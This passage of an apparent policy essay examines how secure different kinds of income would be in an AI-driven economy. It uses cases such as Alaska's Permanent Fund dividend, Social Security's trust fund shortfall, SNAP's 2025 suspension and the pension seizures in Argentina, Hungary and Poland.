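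If AI left few jobs to refuse, the state would lose its strongest ground for stopping the benefit completely. But the right belongs only to people who cannot support themselves, and the state may require them to use their own income and assets first. A poor household that started receiving a small AI dividend could therefore lose a similar amount of benefit, which would change the source of its income without making it better off.

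### Control over capital

The questions above concern how a household could lose its income, but much of the debate about AI and redistribution concerns who controls the capital that produces that income. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank the main proposals on this basis. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which in their essay includes robots able to do physical work. Trammell also co-wrote the essay on capital and wages discussed earlier. The table shows Trammell and Ho's ranking next to the legal classes used here.

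| Proposal | Individual control, according to Trammell and Ho | Legal class |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic giving | None | Charity |
| Universal basic income | Very limited: citizens elect the people who tax and regulate firms | Anything from an executive grant to a constitutional entitlement |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Somewhat more: the state also votes as a shareholder | Anything from a yearly appropriation to units in a pooled fund |
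| Universal basic capital | More: citizens hold the shares and can vote them | Directly held assets or restricted accounts |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Most: each owner can also direct, shut down or destroy equipment | The same as without the switches |

The degree of control that a source of income gives people does not determine its legal class. A constitutionally guaranteed basic income would be harder to end than a fund dividend that the legislature sets each year, although Trammell and Ho are right that the fund gives citizens more control. Non-voting shares are as hard to confiscate as voting shares, even though they give their owner no say in the company. A farmer who rents a field for a year at a time decides how to use it but loses it if the landlord does not renew the lease. Trammell and Ho also warn that control has more than one dimension, since a democratic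 fund that uses its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence over companies than millions of separate small holdings would.

Even so, control may affect how long a legal claim survives. Trammell and Ho describe a common worry about universal basic income that resembles Kulveit's doubts about democracy. They note that democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because elites needed skilled workers and because literate, urban workers could organise strikes more easily. That ability to strike would disappear if robots did all the work.

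Trammell and Ho think this argument may be too fatalistic, because every developed country already makes large transfers to old, disabled and destitute people whose labour has little market value. They compare these transfers to a game among taxpayers. A rich person who cheats on taxes is punished by a legal system that other taxpayers fund, and each of them keeps paying because they would be punished too if they cheated. In principle, the wealthy could sustain universal charity in a similar way without any law, by refusing to cooperate with anybody who did not give. But they could also renegotiate among themselves and leave out the poor, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on charity enforced this way.

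Pensioners are good evidence that people can keep receiving transfers after they stop being useful as workers, but this evidence comes from countries where most other adults still work and expect to grow old. It is weaker evidence about a society where nearly everyone lives on transfers. Recipients there would be a large majority of voters, so their income would depend on whether elections still had any effect on policy.

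The kill switch is meant for a world in which courts might not enforce people's rights. If each citizen owned some equipment and could turn it off, people could withhold their capital as strikers withhold their labour, without needing a judge. Trammell and Ho offer the idea mainly as an extreme illustration and warn of immense risks to critical infrastructure. Like a strike, it would also need many participants, because one household switching off one machine would put little pressure on anyone. Still, it would offer protection that the secure-claim share cannot measure, since the share would stay the same if courts stopped enforcing people's rights.

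Trammell and Ho also ask why the state should distribute capital when people could buy it with their basic income. Buying it legally turns a revocable payment into an owned asset. Somebody who puts $100 of a monthly grant into shares still has the shares if the grant ends. This works only for people who can spare the $100 and start early enough. Trammell and Ho add that many people might save too little or invest badly, and that a large fund might invest more cheaply than small savers can. They also say that widely held capital might protect even people who own none from the political power of the very rich.

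### Social Security as a hard case

Social Security paid benefits to 70 million people in December 2025. It is a statutory entitlement with strong political support, but part of its benefits will lapse in about six years unless Congress acts.

Congress can cut or end Social Security benefits by passing an ordinary law, and nothing obliges it to give notice. Pensioners can appeal and then sue if officials underpay them, but since the Nestor case they have had almost no remedy against a change in the law. Money they have already received is their property, and the government cannot take it back merely by changing its mind.

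The risk of lapse comes from how the programme is financed. Workers and employers together pay a tax of 12.4% on earnings up to a yearly limit, and the money goes into two trust funds, one for retired workers and survivors and a smaller one for disabled workers. Benefits can come only from these funds. In 2025 the programme took in $1,449 billion and cost $1,609 billion, and covered the difference from reserves, which fell to $2,561 billion. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) projects that the retirement fund can pay full benefits until 2032, and the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026) gives the fourth quarter of that year. After that, continuing income would cover 78% of retirement and survivors' benefits. If Congress changed the law to let the two funds share money, full payments would last until 2034. Income would then cover 83% of the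 combined programme's costs, falling to 65% by 2100.

The Congressional Budget Office expects a deeper cut. In its Senate testimony, *Social Security's Finances* (Dahl, 2026), it projects that retirement and survivors' benefits would be 7% lower in fiscal year 2032 and an average of 28% lower from 2033 to 2036. The law does not specify how to divide the loss. The office assumes everyone would lose the same percentage, but a different rule could spare the poorest pensioners or new claimants.

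Pensioners would remain legally entitled to the full amount. But another law, the Antideficiency Act, forbids officials to spend more than a fund contains, and anyone who knowingly did so could go to prison for up to two years. The Congressional Research Service thinks that pensioners who sued for the missing money would probably lose, because the Constitution allows no payment from the Treasury without an appropriation, even to satisfy a court judgment. They would have to wait until the fund could pay or Congress changed the law. Political deadlock protects the benefit until the money runs out, since a cut before then requires new legislation, but afterwards it would keep the cut in place.

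Congress rescued Social Security in 1983, when the programme was only months from being unable to pay in full (Huston 2026, *Social Security*). But the rescue reduced benefits by delaying a cost-of-living increase for six months, making up to half of some people's benefits taxable and gradually raising the full retirement age from 65 to 67. Presidents have since set up three commissions that dealt with the programme's finances, and Congress has acted on none of their recommendations. The long-run gap is now 4.42% of taxable earnings, compared with 1.82% before the 1983 reform. To close it for 75 years, Congress would have to immediately raise the payroll tax by 4.25 percentage points or cut all benefits by 25.2%. If it waited until 2034, it would have to raise the tax by 4.90 points or cut benefits by 28.5%. The 1983 precedent makes a last-minute rescue likely, but it gives no reason to expect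 that every benefit would be spared.

How to classify a household's income depends on how cautious one wants to be. Suppose a retired woman receives $24,000 a year from Social Security and $6,000 in dividends. Her strict secure-claim share is 20%, because an ordinary majority could amend the law that provides her Social Security. Her broad share, which counts both sources, is 100%. But if she expects to live well beyond 2032, the broad share should include only the part of her benefit that continuing revenue would cover. At the Trustees' projection of 78%, that part is $18,720, which lowers her broad share to 82% of her current income.

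These projections assume that wages keep growing. Payroll taxes provide 96% of the programme's revenue excluding interest, so a fall in wages would reduce what the fund can pay even to people who retired long ago. If taxable earnings were a fifth lower than projected when the reserves ran out, and benefits and other revenue were as projected, continuing income would cover about 63% of retirement and survivors' benefits instead of 78%. The retired woman would then receive about $15,100 from Social Security, even though Congress had not voted to cut benefits.

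## How often transfers and public dividends have been cut

Officials may never use their power to cut a payment, so one has to check the legal ranking against what governments have done. Alaska, which has one of the longest records of any public dividend, has paid its residents every year since 1982 from a fund that the state constitution protects.

### A protected fund with an unprotected dividend

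In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the constitution so that at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and similar revenue goes into the Permanent Fund. The state may only invest the principal and would need another amendment to spend it. But the fund's income goes into an earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority, as the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource* explains. At the end of 2025 the principal stood at $73.8 billion and the reserve at $12.5 billion, according to the corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026).

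The dividend comes out of the income, under a formula in an ordinary statute. The state takes 21% of the fund's net income over the past five fiscal years, sets half of that aside and divides it equally among eligible residents:

dividend = (0.21 × five-year net income × 0.5) / recipients

According to figures from the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, the fund's net income was $21.4 billion in the five years to June 2023. The formula therefore gave $2.25 billion, or about $3,600 for each of the 624,354 recipients before some adjustments, but each received $1,312.

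The gap dates from 2016, when the state faced severe budget shortfalls. In May the legislature appropriated an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. In June Governor Bill Walker used his line-item veto to reduce this to $695.65 million. Legislators met in July but did not override the veto. An override would have required the votes of three quarters of them. Each eligible Alaskan received $1,022 that year, about half of what the legislature's appropriation would have paid.

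State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. They argued that the 1976 amendment allowed the legislature to set aside fund income permanently by statute, which would have prevented the governor from cutting the dividend. They relied on the amendment's last sentence, under which the income goes to the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law". The Alaska Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Alaska's constitution forbids the state to dedicate revenue to a special purpose, because its framers wanted the legislature and the governor to weigh all spending programs against one another every year. The court held that the 1976 exception to this ban covers money going into the fund but not money coming out, so the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

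The formula is still in statute, but legislators don't have to follow it. The court cited an earlier case in which it had let a governor veto money for a "longevity bonus" that a statute required the state to pay. In Alaska, a payment that appears to be a statutory entitlement may therefore depend on a yearly appropriation.

McGee (2020), in *Did the Alaska Supreme Court Get it Right in its Decision*, objects that the court read "provided" in the amendment as "supplied", which he considers neither a common nor an ordinary reading in that context. He also describes the original dividend as automatic, requiring no appropriation, whereas the court found that the legislature had appropriated the money every year since 1982, apparently as a precaution. The legal status of Alaskans' claim to the dividend was unsettled for more than three decades, and the court settled it only after a governor had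 cut the payment.

### Alaska's payments since the ruling

In 2017 the legislature set the dividend at $1,100 instead of using the formula, which would have given about $2,350 according to Alaska Public Media (2017). Since the 2019 fiscal year, the fund's yearly transfer, limited by law to 5% of the fund's average value, has gone to the general fund, and legislators decide how much of it to pay out as dividends. The table compares the formula, applied to the fund's published income, with the payments per person in the Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *PFD Payment/Person, FY19-25* (2025). The payments for 2022 and 2024 include extra money for energy costs, and the formula figure for 2024 is a projection from the end of 2023.

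| Year | Under the formula | Appropriated | Share of formula | Paid per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1,885m | $1,076m | 57% | $1,606 |
| 2020 | $1,905m | $680m | 36% | $992 |
| 2021 | $2,511m | $739m | 29% | $1,114 |
| 2022 | $2,650m | $2,100m | 79% | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $2,248m | $882m | 39% | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $2,286m | $1,105m | 48% | $1,702 |

Over these six years Alaskans received 49% of the formula amount. The 2022 payment of $3,284 was the highest in the dividend's history, but it was still below the formula amount. *Brad Keithley's Chart of the Week* makes a similar calculation for 2016 to 2023 and finds that the cut was larger than the payment in five of the eight years. Keithley campaigns against the cuts and calls them a tax, but his method follows the statute.

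The Alaska Permanent Fund grew from $52.8 billion in mid-2015 to $83 billion in September 2025, while its dividend fell from $2,072 to $1,000. The 2025 dividend was the smallest in the state's history after adjusting for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The dividend fell despite the fund's growth because the state had come to depend on the same money, which now supplies about two thirds of its general revenue. To pay residents more, legislators would have to spend less on services such as schools or raise money in some other way.

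Lack of money does not explain the size of Alaska's latest dividend. In April 2026, a budget with a dividend of roughly $3,800 reached the House floor, but paying it required a supermajority to approve drawing nearly $1.5 billion from savings. Three minority Republicans helped the majority remove that dividend, and the House settled on about $1,500 (KTOO, *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend*, 2026). The Senate then voted for $1,000 plus a $150 energy rebate, although high oil prices had by then erased an expected $500 million deficit (KTOO, *Alaska Senate approves $13.9 billion draft state budget and $1,150 payments*, 2026). The final budget, which passed the House by 21 votes to 19, provided $1,000 plus a $200 energy payment, about two thirds less than the sum proposed some six weeks earlier.

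Election years seem to raise Alaska's dividend. Brooks (2025), in *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, notes that lawmakers have recently approved larger dividends in those years, and the payments of 2022, 2024 and 2026 were each higher than the year before. But the payment has also tripled and then fallen by 60%, so households cannot plan around it.

Some Alaskans spend the dividend on new tyres or a holiday, while for others it is a vital supplement (Fortune, 2025). *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (Berman, 2024) estimates that the dividend has reduced the number of Alaskans in poverty by 20% to 40% since 1990. Without it, up to 15% of the state's children would live in poor families instead of 10%. The effect has weakened since 2000 because inflation has eroded the dividend's value. In 2015, the last year before the veto, dividends kept about 25,000 people out of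 poverty, according to *New report from ISER analyzes how PFDs reduce poverty in Alaska* (Saport, 2017).

Two proposals from 2026 would change the dividend's legal class. In one, Walker, running for governor again ten years after his veto, suggested ending the programme with a single payment of $10,000 (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). Invested in a fund that pays out 4% a year, that payment would yield $400 a year, a third of the 2026 dividend. No legislature could vote that income away, but children born later would presumably get nothing.

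The other proposal is to put the dividend into the constitution. Governor-elect Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins has said he would consider this as part of a wider compromise, according to Keithley's *The fiscal amendment* (2026). One version would require the legislature to appropriate dividends under a formula set by ordinary law. This would protect the dividend much less than it appears to, because an ordinary majority could rewrite the formula to pay each resident one dollar. Keithley wants the constitution to reserve half of the fund's yearly transfer for residents. He calculates that this would pay about 29% less than the current statute provides for between 2028 and 2036, but the statute does little to ensure that residents receive that amount. Half of the $4.0 billion transfer for the 2027 fiscal year would be about $3,200 a person, well over twice what Alaskans received in 2026.

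### Food benefits in the 2025 shutdown

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps about 42 million Americans buy food, giving them an average of $187 a month each. It is a statutory entitlement, so by law officials must pay every eligible household that applies. But the money comes from yearly appropriations, so if Congress doesn't pass a budget, people still qualify for benefits but there is no funding to pay them.

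This happened when the federal government shut down on 1 October 2025. The Department of Agriculture had indicated that it would keep paying benefits from its contingency reserves. Later that month, it said the reserves were for disasters such as hurricanes and announced that nobody would be paid on 1 November. This was the first suspension in the programme's history, according to Lessmeier (2026), in *The Battle Over SNAP Benefits and its Aftermath*. The statute did not force the suspension. During the 35-day shutdown of 2018–19, the first Trump administration took steps to keep the benefits going, according to The New Republic's *SNAP Is Back, but Trust Is Broken*.

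States, cities and charities sued, and two judges told the government to keep the programme running. The administration then offered partial payments from a reserve of $4.65 billion, enough for about half a normal month's benefits, according to Fortune (2025). A judge in Rhode Island found this inadequate because working out partial benefits would delay them, and ordered full payment by 7 November. The Supreme Court paused his order while an appeals court considered it. By then some states had already paid in full, and the department sent them a memo telling them to "immediately undo" the payments (Saudi Gazette, *Many SNAP recipients remain in limbo*). The appeals court upheld the order for full payment, and another ruling blocked the attempt to recover the money. The shutdown ended on 12 November.

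SNAP recipients therefore had a legal remedy, unlike Alaskans, and courts applied it within days. But some recipients waited days or weeks for money they needed to buy food every week, and others had their cards declined after the money arrived. Lessmeier mentions a mother in Minnesota who received her full benefits but was afraid to spend them in case the government took them back.

Congress made a larger but less dramatic cut in July 2025, when it passed a law that reduces SNAP spending by about $187 billion through 2034. The programme costs more than $8 billion a month, so the cut averages roughly a fifth of its present budget each year. As the Nestor case showed, courts offer almost no protection against a cut of this kind.

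### The expanded child tax credit

The expanded child tax credit expired without Congress having to vote to end it. In March 2021 Congress raised the credit, for that year only, from $2,000 a child to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older ones. It also let parents with little or no income claim the full amount, and the tax authorities paid half of it in monthly instalments from July to December. The House passed an extension in November, but the evenly divided Senate never passed it. The monthly payments stopped, the credit went back to $2,000, and the poorest parents again could not claim all of it.

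Child poverty was 9.7% in 2020, 5.2% in 2021 and 12.4% in 2022 under the Census Bureau's supplemental measure, which counts taxes and benefits. The lapse of the expanded child tax credit explains only part of the rise from 2021 to 2022. The bureau estimates that the whole credit, including the part that remained after 2021, kept about 2.9 million children, or about 4% of all children, out of poverty in 2021. Rising prices and the end of the pandemic stimulus payments also pushed the rate up.

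### Payments to people who do not work

Old-age pensions are the strongest evidence against expecting frequent cuts. US Social Security has paid monthly benefits since 1940, through wars, recessions and every government shutdown, and Congress has never made a large cut to the benefits of all existing pensioners. This record supports Trammell and Ho's view that transfers to people who do not work can last indefinitely. The Economic Innovation Group found that transfers as a whole have more than doubled as a share of Americans' income since 1970.

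Congress has, however, taken benefits away from small groups of Social Security recipients. It stopped paying deportees such as Ephram Nestor, and in 1981 it passed a law that ended, over several years, payments to college students whose parents had died, retired or become disabled. Some people can therefore lose benefits they were counting on even when the programme itself survives for decades.

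Pensioners elsewhere have fared worse. Greek governments cut pensions already in payment several times after 2010 to meet the terms of international loans. In 2009, during a severe recession, Latvia's parliament cut pensions by 10%, and by 70% for pensioners who had jobs. Latvia's Constitutional Court struck down these cuts before the end of the year, and the state had to repay the money. The court enforced a constitutional right to social security in old age despite the financial crisis, whereas Alaskans' claim to their dividend rested only on a statute.

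### Which designs survive

Political scientists call the cutting of social programmes retrenchment, and they have argued since the 1990s about how much of it there has been. Paul Pierson, in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), studied Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, who both wanted large cuts and achieved smaller ones. His explanation was that recipients know at once what they have lost and can organise, while each taxpayer's gain is small and hard to notice.

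Politicians who want to cut transfers look for methods that recipients will not notice. In 1980 Thatcher's government stopped raising the basic state pension in line with earnings and linked it to prices alone. No pensioner received a smaller payment, but pensions fell steadily behind wages. Inflation can reduce a transfer's value even more, without any vote. Berman (2018) reports that this happened to Iran's cash transfer, which started in 2011 at 29% of median family income.

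Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme disputed Pierson's view that welfare states had been resilient in a 2003 article, *New Politics and Class Politics in the Context of Austerity and Globalization*. Spending is a poor measure of cuts because it rises with unemployment even if each unemployed person gets less. They instead measured how much of a worker's wage was replaced by legally guaranteed benefits during sickness or unemployment, or after an accident at work, in 18 countries from 1975 to 1995. By that measure, several countries had made significant cuts, with the largest in Britain, and cuts were less likely where left-wing parties held office. James Allan and Lyle Scruggs (2004) also found that right-wing governments had reduced sickness and unemployment benefits since the early 1980s.

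These findings conflict less than the debate suggests because they concern different kinds of programme. Pierson's best examples of survival are large programmes that benefit many voters, such as American pensions, whereas Korpi and Palme studied insurance that relatively few people draw on at any one time. Workers who expect to receive a pension later also support it, while people who never expect to be unemployed have less reason to defend unemployment benefit.

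A payment to everybody may not be the safest kind. In 1998 Korpi and Palme argued that benefits targeted at the poor attract so little support that they redistribute less than broad ones do. But when Ive Marx and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2013 with more countries and newer data, they found that the relationship between targeting and redistribution had become very weak. Pierson also doubted that universal programmes are generally safer than means-tested ones.

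Alaska also gives reason to doubt that broad coverage protects a payment. In 2024 the state paid its dividend to 84% of the population, so nearly every voter had a direct interest in a larger one, but the legislature still paid less than half of the formula amount. Broad coverage helps a payment if few people oppose it, but it gives a universal dividend no advantage over the services that compete with it for funding, because everybody uses those too. Keithley adds that well-off residents gain from the cuts, because the likely alternative is a tax on their income.

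Whether a payment continues without a new vote seems to matter more. Alaska's dividend, the food benefits of November 2025 and the expanded child credit all needed one, and in each case legislators either could not agree or agreed on a smaller payment. Social Security needs no vote until its reserves run out, so its supporters have only had to block cuts, which is far easier than assembling a majority every year. Permanent funding is probably the best protection for a payment that rests on ordinary law, though a determined majority can still remove that funding.

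### A rough yearly rate

Calculating a probability from this record requires a definition of a large cut. The table counts any fall of at least 25% in dollar terms from one year's payment to the next, or any nationwide failure to pay a month's benefits on time. The Alaskan figures come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, plus the $1,000 paid in 2025 and the $1,200 announced in the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

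| Payment | Years | Large cuts | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's dividend under the formula | 1983–2015 | 4 in 33 | 12% |
| Alaska's dividend set by yearly decision | 2016–2026 | 4 in 11 | 36% |
| Federal food benefits | 1965–2026 | 1 in 62 | 1.6% |
| Social Security retirement benefits | 1941–2026 | 0 in 86 | 0% |

Alaska's dividend fell four times before 2016, but not because politicians chose to cut it. In 1983 it dropped from a flat first payment of $1,000, and in 2003, 2009 and 2012 it fell because the fund's income had fallen. An owner of units in the fund would have faced much the same risk. The later falls, in 2016, 2020, 2023 and 2025, were mostly political. In 2020, for example, the formula amount rose by 1% while the payment fell by 38%.

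These rates are very uncertain. With only eleven observations, Alaska's recent record is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 11% and 69%. Social Security's 86 years without a large cut are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.4%. Both calculations assume that each year is independent of the last, which is false in Alaska, where a generous election year makes a steep fall the next year more likely. The choice of programmes also affects the result, because Alaska's dividend is well known partly for its cuts and Social Security partly for having lasted.

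The rates also depend on what counts as a large cut. If the end of the pandemic supplements to food benefits in 2023 counted as one, the rate for that programme would double to 3.2%. The expanded child credit has no meaningful rate, because Congress enacted it for a single year. The table also leaves out slow reductions, such as the British change of 1980, even though they may cost recipients more than a sudden cut.

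Even a low yearly rate of large cuts matters to someone who has to live on a payment for decades. At 1.6% a year, the chance of at least one large cut over 30 years is about 39%. At the recent rate for Alaska's dividend, it is above 80% over four years.

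## How owned assets have been lost

In 2008, Argentina's Congress voted by ordinary majorities to take over the retirement accounts of 9.5 million people, about a month after the government announced the plan. The classification ranks owned assets above transfers because no ordinary vote is supposed to end an owner's claim. Since such votes did so in Argentina, owners' claims need the same test as those of Alaskans and recipients of food benefits.

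### Three takeovers of pension accounts

From 1994, Argentine workers could pay their pension contributions into the state system or into a restricted personal account run by a private company. The Senate voted 46 to 18 to abolish these accounts (MercoPress, *Government hails nationalization of pension funds*, 2008), and the companies had to hand over the assets before 15 December. The US Social Security Administration's *International Update, December 2008* (2008) puts their value at about $22 billion, while *Pension Privatization and Reversal of Pension Reforms in Argentina* (Bertranou, Cetrángolo and colleagues, 2018) gives $25.5 billion.

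In return, the statute *Sistema Integrado Previsional Argentino* (2008) credited the account holders' years of contributions towards a state pension and guaranteed them benefits equal to or better than those they already had. Bertranou and colleagues note that this guarantee was nearly impossible to define, because the accounts had never promised a particular pension. The statute mentions compensation only for the companies that ran the accounts, capped at their share capital and payable in government bonds.

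The retirement savings that Congress took over were mainly those the law had required people to make. Pensioners who had already bought annuities continued to receive payments from their insurance companies. Workers who had made voluntary contributions could move them to the state or leave them with a private manager.

Few Argentines objected. One survey found 89.5% support for government control of pensions in late 2008, and both main trade union federations backed the law. Financial markets were collapsing, and savers had already seen their accounts lose much of their value once, even though they still owned them. In late 2001 the government forcibly rescheduled the public debt that the funds held and converted it from dollars into pesos, according to Project Syndicate's *Preying on Pensions*. That debt had made up more than 60% of the funds' portfolios in mid-2001.

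Hungary's government took over similar accounts without formally confiscating them. In October 2010 parliament diverted all new contributions to the state for 14 months. In December it decided that anyone who kept a private account would earn no further rights to a state pension, which was supposed to provide 75% of their retirement income, although their employers still had to pay into the state system. Members had until 31 January 2011 to declare that they were staying, and the state moved everyone else automatically. About 97% left the private funds, and the state received about $11 billion, according to Szikra (2018), in *Reversing Privatization and Re-Nationalizing Pensions in Hungary*. A year later the few who had stayed regained their rights to a state pension.

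In *E.B. v. Hungary* (2013), a woman who had kept her private pension account complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Hungary had expropriated her contributions. The court found no interference with her property, because her old contributions were still in her account, her later ones had earned her a state pension, and she had chosen to keep the account. It did not have to decide whether Hungary had wronged the far larger group of people whose savings it moved because they had not objected in time.

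Three years later the same court protected a transfer as property. In *Béláné Nagy v. Hungary* (2016) it ruled for a woman who had paid social insurance contributions for more than twenty years and had received a disability pension since 2001. She lost the pension after officials changed how they assessed disability, according to LawEuro's *Protection of property (Article 1 of Protocol No. 1)*. The court awarded her damages. She won under the same article of the European Convention on Human Rights that had not helped a Hungarian with a private account, which is the reverse of what the classification predicts.

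A Polish law of December 2013 cancelled 51.5% of the units in every member's pension fund account, according to *Konstytucyjne konsekwencje zmian w OFE*, a constitutional analysis by the think tank FOR. On 3 February 2014 the funds had to transfer assets worth 153 billion zlotys to the state's social insurance institution, according to *New Legal Standards for Investment Policy of Open Pension Funds* (2015). Nearly all of these assets were government debt or bonds for building motorways. The finance ministry then redeemed the securities, which cut public debt by 145 billion zlotys, or 8.5% of GDP, according to Jakubowski's *Open pension funds market after the reform of 2014*. He considers the gain temporary, because the state now owes larger pensions to an ageing population.

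A Pole with 100,000 zlotys in an account thus kept 48,500, mostly in shares, and got an entry in the state's pension records for the rest. *Unprivatizing the pension system* (Hagemejer, Makarski and Tyrowicz, 2015) estimates from a model of the economy that the Polish changes of 2011 and 2013 lower pensions relative to wages and leave people worse off. The Constitutional Tribunal nevertheless found the reform largely legal (IPE, *Polish pension reform 'largely legal', Constitutional Tribunal rules*). It regarded the money as part of the public pension system, regardless of whose name was on the account.

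### The gold recall of 1933

The United States has also made its citizens give up an asset they owned outright. On 5 April 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt ordered everyone in the country to deliver their gold coins, bullion and gold certificates to the banking system by 1 May. People could keep $100 in coins, rare coins, and gold they needed for their work. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed risked a $10,000 fine and ten years in prison.

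The government paid owners the official price of $20.67 an ounce, which it set itself. In January 1934 it raised the price to $35. Someone who had handed in 100 ounces received $2,067 for gold that was worth $3,500 nine months later, and the government kept the difference.

Many bonds of the time had a clause that let the holder demand payment in gold or its value, and Congress cancelled these clauses in June 1933. John Perry, who owned a $10,000 government bond, sued for the $16,931 he would have received at the new gold price. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress had no power to break the government's own promise. But Perry got no extra money, because the Court also held that he had suffered no recoverable loss, since he could not legally have kept the gold or sold it on a free market.

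### Pension guarantees in Illinois and Detroit

The Illinois and Michigan constitutions protect public employees' pensions in almost the same words, as a contract whose benefits shall not be "diminished or impaired".

The clause protected pensions in Illinois. In December 2013, when the state's pension funds were more than $100 billion short, the legislature passed a law that reduced pensioners' annual increases and raised the retirement age for younger employees. The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously struck it down in May 2015. The state had argued that a fiscal emergency allowed the cuts, but the court held that the clause had no exception for emergencies and that the legislature could have raised more revenue.

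Detroit filed for bankruptcy in July 2013. That December, Judge Steven Rhodes ruled that the pension clause in Michigan's constitution protected pensions only as contracts, so they could be cut under federal bankruptcy law like other contractual debts. Under the plan he approved in 2014, most retired city workers lost 4.5% of their pensions and all future cost-of-living increases. Retired police officers and firefighters kept their basic pensions but lost about half of their future increases. Charitable foundations, the state and the city's art museum contributed $816 million, partly to save the museum's collection from sale. Without that money, the pension cuts would have been far deeper.

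The outcomes differed because American states cannot go bankrupt under federal law, but cities can if their state permits it. Assessing an accrued pension therefore also requires checking whether whoever owes the money can go bankrupt, which the classification left out. Owning a financial asset did not help in Detroit either. Investors in the city's better-secured general obligation bonds accepted 74 cents on the dollar, a bigger proportional loss than the cut to most basic pensions.

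### Losses without a seizure

Owners can lose income even when every court upholds their title, most commonly by selling assets in a bad year. Suppose the household with $750,000 in fund units, which pay out 4% a year, needs the full $30,000 to live on. The units then lose 40% of their value and take three years to recover. The payout drops to $18,000, and the household sells units each year to cover the difference. By the time prices recover, it has sold about 8% of its units, so its income settles at $27,500. A household with only $75,000 in units that needs $20,000 for medical treatment during the same slump must sell 44% of them.

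Russia's privatisation combined several of these risks. From October 1992 the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, which could be exchanged for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers immediately because consumer prices were soaring and they needed cash. Others gave them to investment funds, some of which disappeared with the money. Within a few years a small number of people controlled much of the country's industry, although the vouchers had been distributed almost equally.

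Russians who did get shares also faced dilution, in which a company issues new shares cheaply to insiders. If a company worth $1 billion has 100 million shares, each is worth $10. If its managers sell another 100 million to their friends for $2 each, the company is worth $1.2 billion and has 200 million shares, worth $6 each. The original shareholders still have all their shares, but they have lost 40% of their money and half of their voting power. Most rich countries restrict such sales, but small shareholders have to notice a sale and be able to pay a lawyer to challenge it.

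Courts can help victims of fraud recover much of their money, but the process is slow. Bernard Madoff's investment firm collapsed in December 2008, and a US government compensation fund made its last payments to his victims in December 2024. By then, those with approved claims had recovered about 94% of their losses, but this came too late for a pensioner who had needed the money for food in 2009. AI may make such delays worse if forged statements and messages become good enough to hide a theft for years.

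Restrictions on selling would prevent some of these losses. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that universal basic capital should not be transferable, because otherwise it would stop reducing inequality. But if people can neither sell nor empty an account, someone has to hold it for them under rules that the state writes, as was the case with the accounts that Argentina, Hungary and Poland took. A government designing such an account has to weigh the risk that poor people will sell their assets against the risk that a later government will take them.

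Taxation needs neither a needy owner nor a dishonest manager. If K is the value of a household's capital, r the yearly return and τ the tax rate on that return, the household keeps

income after tax = (1 − τ) × r × K

A household with $750,000 of capital, a 4% return and a tax rate of one third keeps $20,000 of its $30,000 annual capital income. It loses as much as it would if a legislature cut a grant of the same size by a third, and an ordinary majority can do either. Growiec and colleagues consider the extreme case. As the tax rate τ approaches 100% and the state shares out the revenue equally, incomes become as equal as if everybody owned the same amount of capital, although a small group still holds all the titles. The secure-claim share should therefore use after-tax income, but even that doesn't show what next year's tax rate will be. Small owners have some protection, because a tax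 can exempt the first few thousand dollars of capital income and small owners far outnumber large ones.

### The objection that property depends on the state

The philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel go further in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), arguing that people have no moral claim to their income before tax because it would not exist without the government that taxes pay for. In their view, what people own depends on the law of contracts, companies, inheritance and bankruptcy, and taxes are part of the same system of rules. They conclude that a tax can't be judged by how much it takes from what people "already" own. Singer (2014), in *Property as the Law of Democracy*, likewise objects to treating property law as only a way of managing the complexity of human dealings. Reich argued that because property depends on law, courts should protect welfare benefits as well.

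The objection to the secure-claim share is that the state creates and enforces property rights, just as it creates and pays benefits. If it can withdraw its support from either, dividends are no safer than grants, and the measure counts one kind of government favour as secure without good reason.

The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Murphy and Nagel's argument is about justice. It shows that ownership cannot settle whether a tax is fair, but not that all legal rules are equally easy to change. The state makes both constitutions and parking regulations, for example, but people expect a constitution to last longer. How long property rights last compared with benefits is a political question, and there are three reasons to expect property rights to last longer.

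An owner can spread assets across countries, whereas a transfer usually comes from one government. A Hungarian with shares in a foreign fund, held through a foreign bank, would have been much harder to pressure than one with a compulsory account in Budapest. But governments can also give residents orders about what they own abroad. In January 1961 President Eisenhower gave Americans until June to get rid of the gold they held abroad. Poor households are also the least likely to have a foreign bank account.

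Taking assets is also more visible than letting a benefit fall behind inflation, so it should provoke more resistance. The pension takeovers don't support this well, because they were highly visible, yet the largest protest in Hungary drew about 3,000 people when some three million had accounts. Promising a pension in exchange seems to have made the loss hard to see, since nobody could be sure whether they would end up poorer.

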